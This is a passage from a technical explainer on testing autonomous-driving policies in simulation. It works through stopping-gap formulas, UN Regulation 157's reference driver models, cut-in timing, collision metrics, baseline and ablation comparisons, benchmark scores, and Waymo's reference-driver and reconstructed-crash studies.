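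The formula can also show that a serious-sounding scenario is easy. In Chen and colleagues' first scenario, the ego vehicle approaches at 50 mph while the lead vehicle holds 30 mph. The minimum gap is 13.4 metres for the example driver and 29.0 metres with the 2.5-second reaction time that Chen and colleagues assume is average for humans. Both are well below even the shorter starting distance of 60 metres.

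### A lead vehicle that brakes

When a lead vehicle brakes, the policy has to notice a change in its speed. At the start there may be no closing speed at all, because both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle still needs 48.3 metres to stop, but the lead vehicle also moves forward while it brakes. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², it travels 400 / 16 = 25 metres, and the difference is the minimum gap:

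minimum gap = v × τ + v² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × a)

Here u is the lead vehicle's initial speed and a is its deceleration. The result, 23.3 metres, corresponds to a following time of about 1.2 seconds at 20 m/s.

This formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough when the lead vehicle brakes harder than the ego vehicle. If it brakes more gently, the vehicles may come closest while both are still moving. Suppose the lead vehicle slows at 4 m/s². The formula then gives −1.7 metres, as if the cars could start with no gap at all. In fact the ego vehicle closes on the lead vehicle during the delay and for another 1.5 seconds, until both are travelling at 11 m/s. For equal starting speeds, and provided the speeds match before the lead vehicle stops, the correct formula is

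minimum gap = a × b × τ² / (2 × (b − a))

This gives 3.4 metres. An evaluator can avoid choosing a formula by stepping both vehicles forward in time and recording the largest reduction in the gap.

The difficulty depends largely on the following distance, which the policy may have set itself. If the lead vehicle starts braking three seconds into a run, a policy that tends to follow closely has already made the test harder. Close following is a legitimate finding, but it is a different problem from slow braking, so the evaluator should record the gap when the lead vehicle starts to brake.

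Below 60 km/h, Regulation 157 prescribes a minimum following distance, which reaches 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. From that distance, the system must avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can. The example driver would need 18.3 metres at 60 km/h if the lead vehicle slowed at 8 m/s², so the rule leaves some margin. The regulation's simulated results for a driver following two seconds behind include no difficult or unavoidable cases, even when the vehicle ahead slows at 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²). Adding hard braking to a log in which the cars are already far apart may therefore create a test that almost any working policy will pass. This is a risk with the Waymo dataset, since Zhang and colleagues found that it under-represents short following distances.

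### A stopped lead vehicle that drives off

A policy could pass every stalled-car test by stopping and never moving again. The evaluator can catch this by making the lead vehicle stand still for a few seconds and then drive away. If the lead vehicle stays still until the ego vehicle has stopped, the minimum gap for the approach is the same as for a stalled car. The evaluator then also checks whether the policy moves off once the road has cleared, without catching up to the lead vehicle too fast.

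In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, an earlier analysis of OpenPilot, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) treated such a failure as a hazard because a car that stops with nothing ahead of it can cause congestion or a collision from behind. In their table of unsafe actions, braking and failing to accelerate are both hazardous when the headway time exceeds a safe value of roughly two to three seconds and the ego vehicle is going no faster than the lead vehicle. Headway time is the distance to the lead vehicle divided by the ego vehicle's speed.

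Headway is undefined when the ego vehicle is stationary, because the calculation divides by zero. A drive-off test therefore needs another criterion, such as how long the ego vehicle takes to start moving after the gap has grown by five metres.

The length of the recording also matters, because eight seconds of simulation is short for a test with both a stop and a restart. A driver who starts at 20 m/s and brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² after a 0.75-second delay stops after 5.75 seconds, leaving little more than two seconds to observe what happens next. Starting at 8 m/s leaves more than five seconds.

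Regulation 157 includes two checks on overcautious driving. The public-road test must include at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic. On a test track, the system must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

### Two measures of danger

*Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed. It is how long the vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. *Required deceleration* is the constant braking that would just prevent contact. For a hazard moving at constant speed, and with braking that starts at once, it is

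required deceleration = w² / (2 × gap)

Time to collision and required deceleration can rank the same situations differently by severity. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and a stalled car is 50 metres ahead. The time to collision is 2.5 seconds and the required deceleration is 4.0 m/s². If instead a car travelling at 15 m/s has just entered the lane 7.5 metres ahead, the time to collision is only 1.5 seconds, but the required deceleration is 1.7 m/s².

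The cut-in has the shorter time to collision, but the stalled car leaves the driver less time to react. With braking at 6 m/s², the driver has 0.83 seconds to react to the stalled car and 1.08 seconds to react to the cut-in. Time to collision does not reflect this difference because it does not account for how much speed the ego vehicle has to lose. Required deceleration does, but it assumes an instant response. The evaluator can correct for that by first subtracting the distance closed during the delay from the gap, which gives required decelerations of 5.7 m/s² for the stalled car and 3.3 m/s² for the cut-in.

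A braking lead vehicle produces a larger discrepancy. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, 24 metres apart, when the lead vehicle starts to slow at 8 m/s². At that moment the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. After 0.75 seconds the time to collision is still 3.6 seconds, which looks comfortable, but the ego vehicle must now brake at 5.9 m/s² to avoid a crash, almost the limit for the example driver. A test that selects dangerous moments by time to collision alone would miss this one.

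### The two driver models in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 separates preventable from unpreventable collisions in its three critical cases by simulating a "competent and careful" human driver. It offers two models of that driver as guidance.

The driver in the first model can only brake. In a cut-in, the driver starts to assess the risk when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, the regulation's limit for normal wandering. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Deceleration then takes 0.6 seconds to build to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². A cut-in counts as dangerous only if the time to collision is under two seconds. When a lead vehicle brakes, the 0.4 seconds begins once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

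The second model predicts whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has gone past. If so, it starts to brake gently when the gap falls below a set distance, and brakes harder as the gap approaches a second, shorter distance. Its settings are a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s².

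The model makes this comparison twice. One check assumes that the other car might brake hard at any moment, and the other assumes that it will hold its speed. In the second check, if the ego vehicle is cruising at a steady speed, the smaller distance is

w × τ + w² / (2 × 6)

This is also the formula for the minimum gap to a slow vehicle. With a closing speed of 5 m/s, it gives 3.75 + 2.08 = 5.8 metres, the figure for the example cut-in.

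Both models represent simplified drivers with fixed reaction times, and other researchers choose very different values. Chen and colleagues use 2.5 seconds, more than three times the second model's delay. A collision that one assumed driver could avoid can easily be unavoidable for another, so anyone who claims that a crash was preventable should always state which driver they assume. Under Regulation 157, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

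Amendments to the regulation have mostly dealt with matters other than the driver models and the cut-in rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a tracking page for vehicle rules, lists four supplements to the current text up to 2025, and none of its summaries mentions a change to either. UN News (2026) reported in June that a forthcoming, broader regulation for automated driving will require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections, so the new rules cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

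### Why cut-ins are harder to specify

A tester can add a stalled car to a recorded drive by specifying little more than its position. A cut-in also requires a starting time, a sideways speed and a definition of when the car is "in the lane". Small differences in these can determine whether a collision is avoidable.

Consider the smooth lane change described earlier, in which a car moves 3.5 metres sideways in three seconds. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and it travels at 15 m/s while the ego vehicle travels at 20. The gap is ten metres when the sideways movement begins. If the ego vehicle does not slow down, the gap shrinks as follows:

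| Moment at which the cut-in might count as having begun | Time | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts to move sideways | 0 s | 10.0 m |
| Its centre is 0.375 m from the middle of its old lane | 0.61 s | 7.0 m |
| Its side reaches the lane marking | 0.96 s | 5.2 m |
| Its side is 0.3 m past the marking | 1.15 s | 4.2 m |

The example driver needs 5.8 metres. The driver avoids the crash if the 0.75-second delay begins at either of the first two moments, but is about 0.6 metres short if it begins when the car reaches the marking. A test report could accurately describe this event as either a "five-metre cut-in" or a "ten-metre cut-in".

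The driver models in Regulation 157 also differ on whether this collision is preventable. The first model starts its assessment with 7.0 metres left but needs 8.8 metres from that point, so it classifies the collision as unpreventable. The second detects the sideways movement after about 0.2 seconds and starts to brake at about 0.95 seconds, with a little over five metres left. Even its comfortable braking rate of 4 m/s² is then enough, so it classifies the collision as preventable.

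A separate rule in the regulation sets the system's actual duty. It uses the last moment in the table, when the outside of the car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the marking. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that point is more than

w / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

This applies if the other car keeps a constant forward speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the threshold is 0.77 seconds, or 3.8 metres. This is shorter than the example driver's 5.8 metres because the two distances are measured from different times. The gap shrinks by 3.6 metres in 0.72 seconds, so the equivalent distance when the movement became visible is 7.4 metres.

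The ten-metre cut-in still has 4.2 metres left at the reference point, so the system has to avoid a collision if the visibility condition holds. The condition holds if the cut-in is timed from the car's first sideways movement, because the car has then been visibly cutting in for 1.15 seconds. If timing starts when the car passes the limit of normal wandering, that falls to 0.54 seconds, and the system has no duty to avoid the collision. If the car changed lanes in half the time, the condition would fail from either starting point.

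A driver may expect a cut-in because the other car is indicating or is coming up fast behind a slow truck. Logs that hold only boxes, speeds and a map do not record indicators, and a car that the evaluator redirects may have had no reason to change lanes in the recording. A policy that fails to anticipate such a car may be no worse than an attentive person. A policy that brakes whenever a neighbouring car drifts slightly would do well on cut-ins but be unpleasant to ride in. The evaluator can detect this by adding cars that drift towards the lane marking and return.

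The timing also depends on the policy, as with interPlan's pedestrians. If the added car changes lanes at a fixed moment in the log, an ego vehicle that has driven 2 m/s slower for the previous three seconds has six metres more space when it does. The evaluator should trigger the lane change at a chosen gap, or report the gap and closing speed that each policy faced.

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that sideways movement complicates the search for hazards. Falsification means searching for a case that breaks a stated safety requirement. The researchers placed an attacking vehicle in front of cars that used adaptive cruise control with a lane-changing rule. The attacker succeeded if it caused a crash among the cars behind while staying safe itself. They compared two ways of finding a successful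 attack. The cross-entropy method samples settings for a pre-written manoeuvre and gradually favours the ones that work. The other method uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that controls its own steering and acceleration.

| Scenario | Successful attacks per 1,000 samples, cross-entropy | Successful attacks per 1,000 samples, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single lane | 528 | 104 |
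| Several lanes | 118 | 155 |

In a single lane, where an attack consists mainly of braking and accelerating, the pre-written manoeuvre worked about half the time. Its success rate fell by more than three quarters on the multi-lane road, where the trained attacker did better. Chang and colleagues suggest that the single-lane result partly reflects behaviour built into the pre-written manoeuvre. The drop fits the idea that a few settings can describe a braking hazard well but a lane-change hazard less well. The evidence is modest, however, because cars on a multi-lane road can also change lanes to escape, which would reduce crashes however well the attack was specified. An attack could also count as a success even if the cars behind could not have avoided the crash, so the counts do not show how many of these attacks would make fair tests.

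### Choosing gaps that reveal skill

Suppose an evaluator places the stalled car 30 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. With braking limited to 6 m/s², even an instant response cannot prevent the crash. A policy that reacts in 0.1 seconds hits the car at 8 m/s, the example driver hits it at almost 15 m/s, and a policy that never brakes hits it at 20 m/s. A collision count does not measure skill here because it treats all three as equal failures. Impact speed does distinguish them. An evaluator who keeps unavoidable scenes should report those scenes separately.

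Including unavoidable scenes in a pass rate also hides differences between policies. If 30 of 100 scenes are unavoidable, and policy A crashes in 40 scenes and policy B in 35, the difference looks small. But both policies crash in all 30 unavoidable scenes, so A crashes in 10 of the 70 avoidable scenes and B in 5, which makes A's failure rate in those scenes twice as high.

Very easy scenes have the opposite problem. With the stalled car 150 metres ahead, a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and braked at only 3 m/s² would stop with more than 30 metres to spare. A pass shows that the policy responds to stationary cars but gives little evidence of how well it does so. A failure is much more informative because it suggests that the policy did not recognise the hazard or has not learned how to respond to it. A few easy scenes are therefore worth including, but including many will push every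 policy's pass rate towards 100%.

The most useful gaps lie around the minimum, and the minimum depends on the assumed driver:

| Hazard, with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s | Delay 0.75 s, braking 6 m/s² | Delay 0.1 s, braking 6 m/s² | Delay 2.5 s, braking 6 m/s² | Delay 0.75 s, braking 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled car | 48.3 m | 35.3 m | 83.3 m | 55.0 m |
| Car moving at 5 m/s | 30.0 m | 20.3 m | 56.3 m | 33.8 m |
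| Lead vehicle braking from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² | 23.3 m | 10.3 m | 58.3 m | 30.0 m |
| Cut-in at 15 m/s | 5.8 m | 2.6 m | 14.6 m | 6.3 m |

A delay of 0.1 seconds is one simulation step, about the best that a policy can achieve in Waymax. A policy with this delay can avoid a stalled car 35.3 to 48.3 metres ahead, but the example driver cannot, so passing a test in this range shows that the policy responded faster than that driver would. The hazards in the table also test different abilities. Reducing the braking limit from 6 to 5 m/s² adds 6.7 metres to the minimum gap for the stalled car but less than half a metre for the cut-in, where reaction time accounts for almost two thirds of the gap.

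Regulation 157 grades its track tests in a similar way. Under the first driver model, a scenario is "avoidable" if braking below 5 m/s² is enough, "difficult" if it takes more, and "unavoidable" if even 7.6 m/s² would fail. With the example's 0.75-second delay, a stalled car would be avoidable beyond 55.0 metres and unavoidable within 41.3 metres. Approval authorities must include difficult and unavoidable scenarios where they exist. The unavoidable ones test whether the system switches off or changes its strategy unreasonably when a crash is imminent.

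The formula also converts the distance at which a policy begins to fail into an equivalent delay. Suppose the policy first hits the stalled car at a starting distance of 60 metres. Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 33.3 metres, so the remaining 26.7 metres correspond to a delay of 1.33 seconds. The policy may instead have reacted sooner and braked more gently. A plot of its speed over time will show whether it did.

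## What each baseline comparison establishes

Suppose a policy hits the stalled car in 10 of 100 edited logs in which a driver with ordinary reactions could have stopped. That figure is hard to judge without baselines, and each baseline tests something different. If an untrained network hits the car in 90 of the same logs, the policy has learned something about braking. If the policy also crashes in 9 of the 100 original, unedited logs, the stalled car may account for few of the crashes. If the Intelligent Driver Model, a two-line formula, hits the car in only 2 of the edited logs, the developer has to explain what the neural network adds.

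### Running the comparison on equal terms

Both drivers should start with the same position, speed and recent history. A policy that takes over with an empty history may behave oddly at first. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by replaying each recording until ChauffeurNet's eight-second trail of past positions had filled, and then letting the network drive.

Test results can vary by chance because a network starts training from random weights, and because some policies and traffic models draw their actions from a probability distribution. Giving both drivers the same random seeds removes some chance differences, though the traffic can still diverge once the drivers behave differently. Repeated runs show how much variation remains. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) ran the same software through Waymo's tests about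 ten times, because messages between its modules can arrive in a different order on each run. The collision score for a group of scenarios changed by 1.5% at the 95th percentile.

Training the same design again can make a larger difference. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) further trained an existing learned planner, Plan-R1, in simulated traffic that had learned to obstruct the ego vehicle. Over three training runs, the new planner's score on a set of hard nuPlan scenes had a standard deviation of 0.40 points out of 100. When the training procedure instead updated the planner and the traffic in alternation, the standard deviation was 1.65 points and one run in three failed. A one-point lead that could be meaningful under the first procedure could therefore be chance variation between runs under the second.

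Planners also have to be compared under the same traffic model. Nie and colleagues tested seven planners in ordinary simulated traffic and again in obstructive traffic. PLUTO, a learned planner, scored higher than Plan-R1 in both, with 76.63 against 75.86 in ordinary traffic and 73.60 against 71.71 in obstructive traffic. But comparing PLUTO's score in obstructive traffic with Plan-R1's score in ordinary traffic would put Plan-R1 more than two points ahead.

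The stopping rule is easier to overlook. If every run ends after eight seconds, a policy that drives slowly may never reach the hazard, and counting that run as a pass rewards slowness. If the run ends as soon as the ego vehicle stops, a policy that brakes for the stalled car avoids any later collision, while one that steers around the car still has to avoid other traffic. The evaluator should use the same time window for both drivers and record separately the runs in which a driver never reached the hazard.

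Scores copied from another paper are a poor substitute for rerunning the baseline. Hallgarten and colleagues report a score of 75 for the learned planner GameFormer on Val14, a standard set of ordinary nuPlan scenes. Nie and colleagues, using a set also called Val14, report 13.32 with traffic that repeats the recording and 8.69 with reactive traffic. A difference that large suggests the two groups ran GameFormer with different settings.

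### An untrained network

An untrained network has the same structure as the policy but random initial weights. If the trained policy crashes less often in the same scenes, training has improved its behaviour there. The comparison is also an easy check on the test, because if untrained networks usually avoid a hazard, avoiding it cannot take much skill. Beating an untrained network is not evidence that the policy is safe, since almost any driver that responds to the road at all should do the same.

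An untrained network can pass the test by chance. Suppose its random weights make it decelerate steadily at 1 m/s² whatever it observes. From 8 m/s, it stops after 32 metres, so it passes a test with a stalled car 40 metres ahead without having responded to the car. A network with different random weights might hold its speed constant and hit every stalled car. The evaluator should therefore test several untrained networks, and also run them on the unedited version of each drive to reveal needless stops.

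A driver that ignores the hazard by design gives a more predictable minimum. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, a driver that repeats the recorded ego path scored 93.53 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 14.76 on the full set of interPlan's hand-edited scenes. The drop is expected, because the human who drove the recorded path never met the added obstacles. But the driver still scored 14.76 without responding to any of the edits, so a score of 15 on interPlan does not show that a planner responds to them.

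### The same policy with a training ingredient removed

An ablation compares two versions of a policy, trained with one component different, such as a penalty for collisions, and run on the same scenes. If everything else is equal, the difference in results measures what that component contributes in those scenes, but it does not show how good either version is.

In 2018, Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of ChauffeurNet. They built them up from plain imitation:

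| Version | How the researchers trained it |
|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only, with the ego vehicle's past motion hidden in half the examples |
| M1 | M0 plus examples that start off-centre or at an angle and return to the lane |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties for collisions, leaving the road and similar errors |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation |
| M4 | M2 with the imitation objective switched off at random in half the examples |

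One test added a parked car on the right shoulder of an undivided two-way street. Four locations and five starting speeds gave 20 variations. M0, M1, M2 and M3 each hit the car about half the time, and M0 sometimes got stuck behind it. M4 hit it in two of the 20 variations and otherwise moved around it and returned to the lane centre.

The comparison between M2 and M4 shows only that switching off imitation in some of the examples reduced collisions with parked cars when the off-centre examples and the penalties were already in place. M0, M1 and M2 had similar collision rates, so neither the off-centre examples nor the penalties helped much in this test without that change. M4 may still need both. Bansal and colleagues credit its success partly to them, but no version tested M4's change without them.

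Other tests ranked the versions differently. When the ego vehicle started off-centre on the approach to a bend, M0 never recovered, M1 and M2 recovered in the slower half of the 20 variations, and M3 and M4 recovered in all of them. The off-centre examples were therefore valuable, although the parked-car test did not show this. In a third test, the ego vehicle approached a slower car on a straight road, again in 20 variations. Some versions braked to a standstill and stayed there. At the highest closing speeds, M3 did better than M4, which tried to pass the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road in two variations. An ablation tested only on parked cars would not have revealed this weakness in M4.

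Bansal and colleagues warn against treating M4's 10% collision rate as a measure of how safely it drives. They had raised the starting speed until the car did not have enough time to move aside in some variations, and they had no perfect driver to show which variations could be passed. M4's two collisions may both have been unavoidable, in which case it drove as well as possible, or a better driver might have avoided one or both. The comparison with M2 is valid in either case because both versions drove the same 20 variations.

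M4 drove far better than M0 in closed loop, but an open-loop test would have ranked M0 higher, because M0's predictions were closer to the human driver's path on 10,000 recorded examples.

The results of more recent ablations also depend on the choice of test. When Nie and colleagues removed the part of their training method that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, the planner's score on hard scenes fell from 80.05 to 77.40, a drop several times the standard deviation between training runs. When they instead removed the part meant to preserve ordinary driving, the score on hard scenes barely changed, from 80.05 to 80.20. The score on randomly chosen scenes, however, fell from 90.71 to 88.60, so testing only on hard scenes would have missed this part's benefit.

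### The same policy on the unedited twin

To find out which crashes the hazard caused, the evaluator should compare each edited log with its unedited twin, scene by scene. Here is an invented example with 100 scenes:

| | Crash in the unedited twin | No crash in the unedited twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash in the edited log** | 5 | 13 |
| **No crash in the edited log** | 1 | 81 |

The policy crashes in 18 edited logs. In five of those scenes it also crashes without the hazard, though perhaps into something else and at a different moment, so at most 13 of the crashes can be confidently attributed to the edit. Recording what the ego vehicle hit, and when, helps determine whether the edit caused any of the other five. In one scene the hazard prevented a crash, perhaps because the policy slowed down for it and so avoided a later collision.

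The twins also show when the policy responds to the hazard. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, both runs are identical until the hazard enters the policy's input, so the response begins by the time the two speed curves separate. This timing requires no assumption about how hard the policy brakes. A policy that brakes at the same place in both runs has not responded to the hazard, even if it stops in time.

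Bansal and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing objects from the scene. They ran M4 on 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign, and on 20 with and without the other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them. The paired runs are good evidence that M4's stops depended on the sign or the stopped vehicle, not just on its own earlier braking. They give little evidence of how well it copes with a difficult hazard, since the same network hit the parked car in two of 20 variations.

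A comparison with twins cannot show that another driver would have done better, because the same policy drives both runs. It can also make a bad policy look better than it is. If a second policy crashes in 40 of the 100 unedited twins, the hazard can add a crash in only the other 60 scenes. Nine new crashes would be fewer than the 13 in the table, but 9 out of 60 is 15%, while 13 out of 94 is about 14%. The second policy is therefore slightly worse in the scenes where the hazard can add a crash.

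A lower score on a benchmark with hazards is weaker evidence than a twin comparison. For example, PDM-Closed scores 92 on Val14 and 42 on interPlan, but the two benchmarks contain different scenes, and interPlan has stricter scoring rules. Some of the 50-point drop must come from the added hazards, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

### A rule-based planner

A rule-based planner follows rules that people wrote and is not trained on recorded driving. If a learned policy crashes more often than a simple rule-based planner in the same scenes, it has not learned even the behaviour that the rules describe. Crashing less often shows an advantage over that planner in those scenes, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the planner may itself perform poorly.

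Hallgarten and colleagues ran three rule-based and five learned planners on interPlan. The learned planners had been trained on ordinary nuPlan recordings, not on the edited scenes. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes (Val14) | Edited scenes (interPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| IDM with MOBIL | Rules | 75 | 31 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
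| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

MOBIL is a rule for deciding when a lane change is safe. Without it, the IDM planner stays in its lane, and so does PDM-Closed, although PDM-Closed can shift sideways a little. These planners did best on a benchmark full of blocked lanes even though they cannot change lanes. The scoring rules and the breakdown by scene type explain much of this result.

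#### How a safe stop scores zero

nuPlan's score has two parts. One is a weighted average of progress, comfort, speed and time to collision. The other is a set of penalties that multiply this average and can reduce it to zero, for example after a collision that the ego vehicle caused. interPlan adds a penalty for failing to get past an obstacle. A planner that drives smoothly up to an accident site, stops at a sensible distance and stays there might earn an average of 80, but the obstacle penalty is zero, and 80 × 0 = 0. A planner that drives into the crashed cars also scores zero.

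IDM's score of 31 is the average over eight scene types. It scored 66 with jaywalking pedestrians and 61 in each of the three lane-change types. It scored zero in the other four types (construction zones, accident sites, parked vehicles to edge past and parked vehicles to overtake) because it cannot leave its lane to pass an obstacle.

The lane-change scenes use a milder rule, so a planner that never changes lanes loses only part of the average. IDM never reached the lane it needed in these scenes, but it never caused a collision and still scored 61. With MOBIL added, the planner reached the required lane in 52% of the scenes, but its collision-avoidance score fell from 100 to 80. Both versions scored 31 overall, although they behaved quite differently.

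Most of PDM-Closed's lead over IDM comes from one scene type. It scored 74 where it only had to edge past a parked vehicle, because it can shift sideways within its lane. It scored 18 in construction zones, 9 in overtaking scenes and 0 at accident sites. With jaywalkers it scored 48, below IDM's 66. PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead when it chooses a speed, and in two of the ten scenes the pedestrian came within that horizon too late for it to avoid them.

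A planner can also pass a test without responding to the hazard. PDM-Open, which ignores other vehicles, got past the parked car in the easiest overtaking scene, the one without oncoming traffic. According to Hallgarten and colleagues, it avoided the car because it failed to follow a bend in the lane.

The scoring suits a benchmark of general driving ability, because a car should not wait forever behind a parked van. To support a claim about collisions, an evaluator should separately report how often the ego vehicle hit something, stopped and stayed behind the obstacle, or got past it. Readers could then see whether a learned policy that scores 25 and a rule that scores 31 differ mainly in how often they crash or in how often they wait.

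#### Scores from 2026

Nie and colleagues report results for newer learned planners on two versions of the benchmark. PDM-Closed's score on one of them, which they call InterPlan10, is almost exactly its 2024 score.

| Planner | Type | InterPlan10 | Full interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 41.81 | 69.64 |
| AWM-Planner (their own) | Learned | 45.92 | 58.74 |
| PLUTO | Learned | 42.87 | 57.74 |
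| Plan-R1 | Learned | 40.95 | 56.64 |
| Flow Planner | Learned | 35.42 | 61.82 |

Learned planners have clearly improved on their 2024 scores of 4 to 25 points, and two of them now beat the rule-based PDM-Closed on InterPlan10. On the full set, PDM-Closed still leads the best learned planner by almost eight points. So whether learned planners outperform rule-based ones depends on the version of the benchmark. The comparison is not independent, because it comes from the AWM-Planner paper, but the paper does report its planner's loss to PDM-Closed on the full set.

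The comparison with Plan-R1 is better evidence for the training method, because AWM-Planner is Plan-R1 with further training. AWM-Planner scored 4.97 points higher than Plan-R1 on InterPlan10 and 2.10 points higher on the full set. Even the best learned planner scored below 46 out of 100 on InterPlan10, so it could still fail in many scenes that a person would expect to get through.

### A reference driver model

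A reference driver model is a simulated human driver that an evaluator uses as a pass mark, like the two in UN Regulation No. 157. Comparing a policy with the model can show that the policy responded to a hazard at least as well as the simulated driver would have, but not whether any real person drives like the model.

Waymo's researchers object to fixed reaction times like those in the regulation because people react faster when a danger develops quickly, and because it is often unclear when to start measuring. Their own model represents a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), meaning sober, awake and already looking at the danger when it arises. Kusano and colleagues point out that nobody drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

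The model works in three steps:

1. *Time the surprise.* An annotator follows written guidelines to mark when another road user's surprising behaviour starts and when the evidence for it is complete. The interval between these moments is the ramp-up time.
2. *Compute the response time.* This is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the ramp-up time. Waymo fitted both numbers to recordings of drivers who were watching the road.
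3. *Try three manoeuvres.* The simulated driver brakes, brakes while swerving left, or brakes while swerving right. The best outcome counts.

Braking builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². From 20 m/s, this driver stops about 26.8 metres after starting to brake, compared with 33.3 metres for a driver who brakes at a constant 6 m/s². Taking the best of three manoeuvres makes the model stricter still, since a real driver has to choose a direction without knowing how it will turn out.

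#### Waymo's acceptance criterion

Waymo compares new software with this reference driver to decide whether the software is ready for the road. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light. Kusano and colleagues divide the scenarios into groups by type of conflict and type of road user. In every group, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver. It must also meet both conditions for all vehicles together, and for all pedestrians and cyclists together.

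A serious-injury event is a collision in which the estimated probability of serious injury exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The groups prevent good results in one area from hiding bad results in another. Software that had 20 fewer collisions with cars than the reference driver, but five more with pedestrians, would have fewer collisions overall but still fail the criterion. For the launch of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criterion.

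Waymo also checks whether the scenarios separate good drivers from worse ones. Before judging the software, the researchers vary the reference driver's response time and test whether the driver's failure rate changes in each group of scenarios. If the rate does not change, the scenarios in that group are too easy or too hard, and the researchers add others.

Waymo partly determines the pass mark because it sets the reference driver's response time. A shorter response time makes the reference driver harder to beat, and Waymo uses a shorter one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they occur on real roads, so meeting the criterion does not establish a crash rate.

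#### Reconstructed fatal crashes

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put Waymo's software in the place of people who had been in real crashes. They started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers excluded crashes that had missing records, involved heavy vehicles, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or happened at places that had since changed, which left 72 crashes.

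The researchers replaced one driver at a time with the software. It replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected action started the conflict, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to react, in 39. The software drove up to the scene normally, and the researchers timed its approach so that it would meet the other road user.

As the initiator, the software avoided every collision by not doing what the human had done, such as failing to give way. It used no emergency manoeuvres. As the responder, it avoided 82% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury in another 10%. The remaining 8% were three crashes in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

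The baseline in this study is the original human driver, who crashed in every case because the researchers chose only crashes. A sample of equally dangerous moments would include many in which the driver avoided a crash. The results support the claim that Waymo's software would probably have avoided most of these particular crashes, as reconstructed. They cannot show how much safer the software is than human drivers in general. They also leave out any mistake that only software would make, because every crash in the set began with human drivers.

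The reference driver is a more demanding baseline. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used it on the same crashes. The paper appeared in April 2026, but a 2022 version has the same figures. The software's simulated drives come from the 2021 study, so the results do not describe the software that Waymo runs today.

Leaving out the three rear-end collisions gives 36 responder cases. In 20 of them, the software avoided the crash without braking harder than 0.5 g or turning sharply. In the other 16 it needed urgent action, and the researchers ran the reference driver on these:

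| Outcome in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collision prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Collision with a lower injury risk than the original crash | 4 | 5 |
| Collision with no reduction in injury risk | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in estimated serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software prevented 12 collisions and the reference driver prevented 10, a difference too small to establish a general advantage. Both drivers avoided a collision in all seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles, so the difference comes entirely from the nine conflicts at intersections. In all six collisions that the reference driver failed to prevent, another vehicle turned left across its path. In three of them, the reference driver had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the software's better results mainly to earlier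 responses, so the comparison is sensitive to the single response time they gave the reference driver in each scenario.

Waymo's researchers ran both studies, built the reference driver and the simulator, and set the rules for deciding when a surprise begins. The outside reconstructions remove one opportunity for bias, and the simulated software had deliberately pessimistic processing delays. Independent researchers would still need access to the software and the model to check the result.

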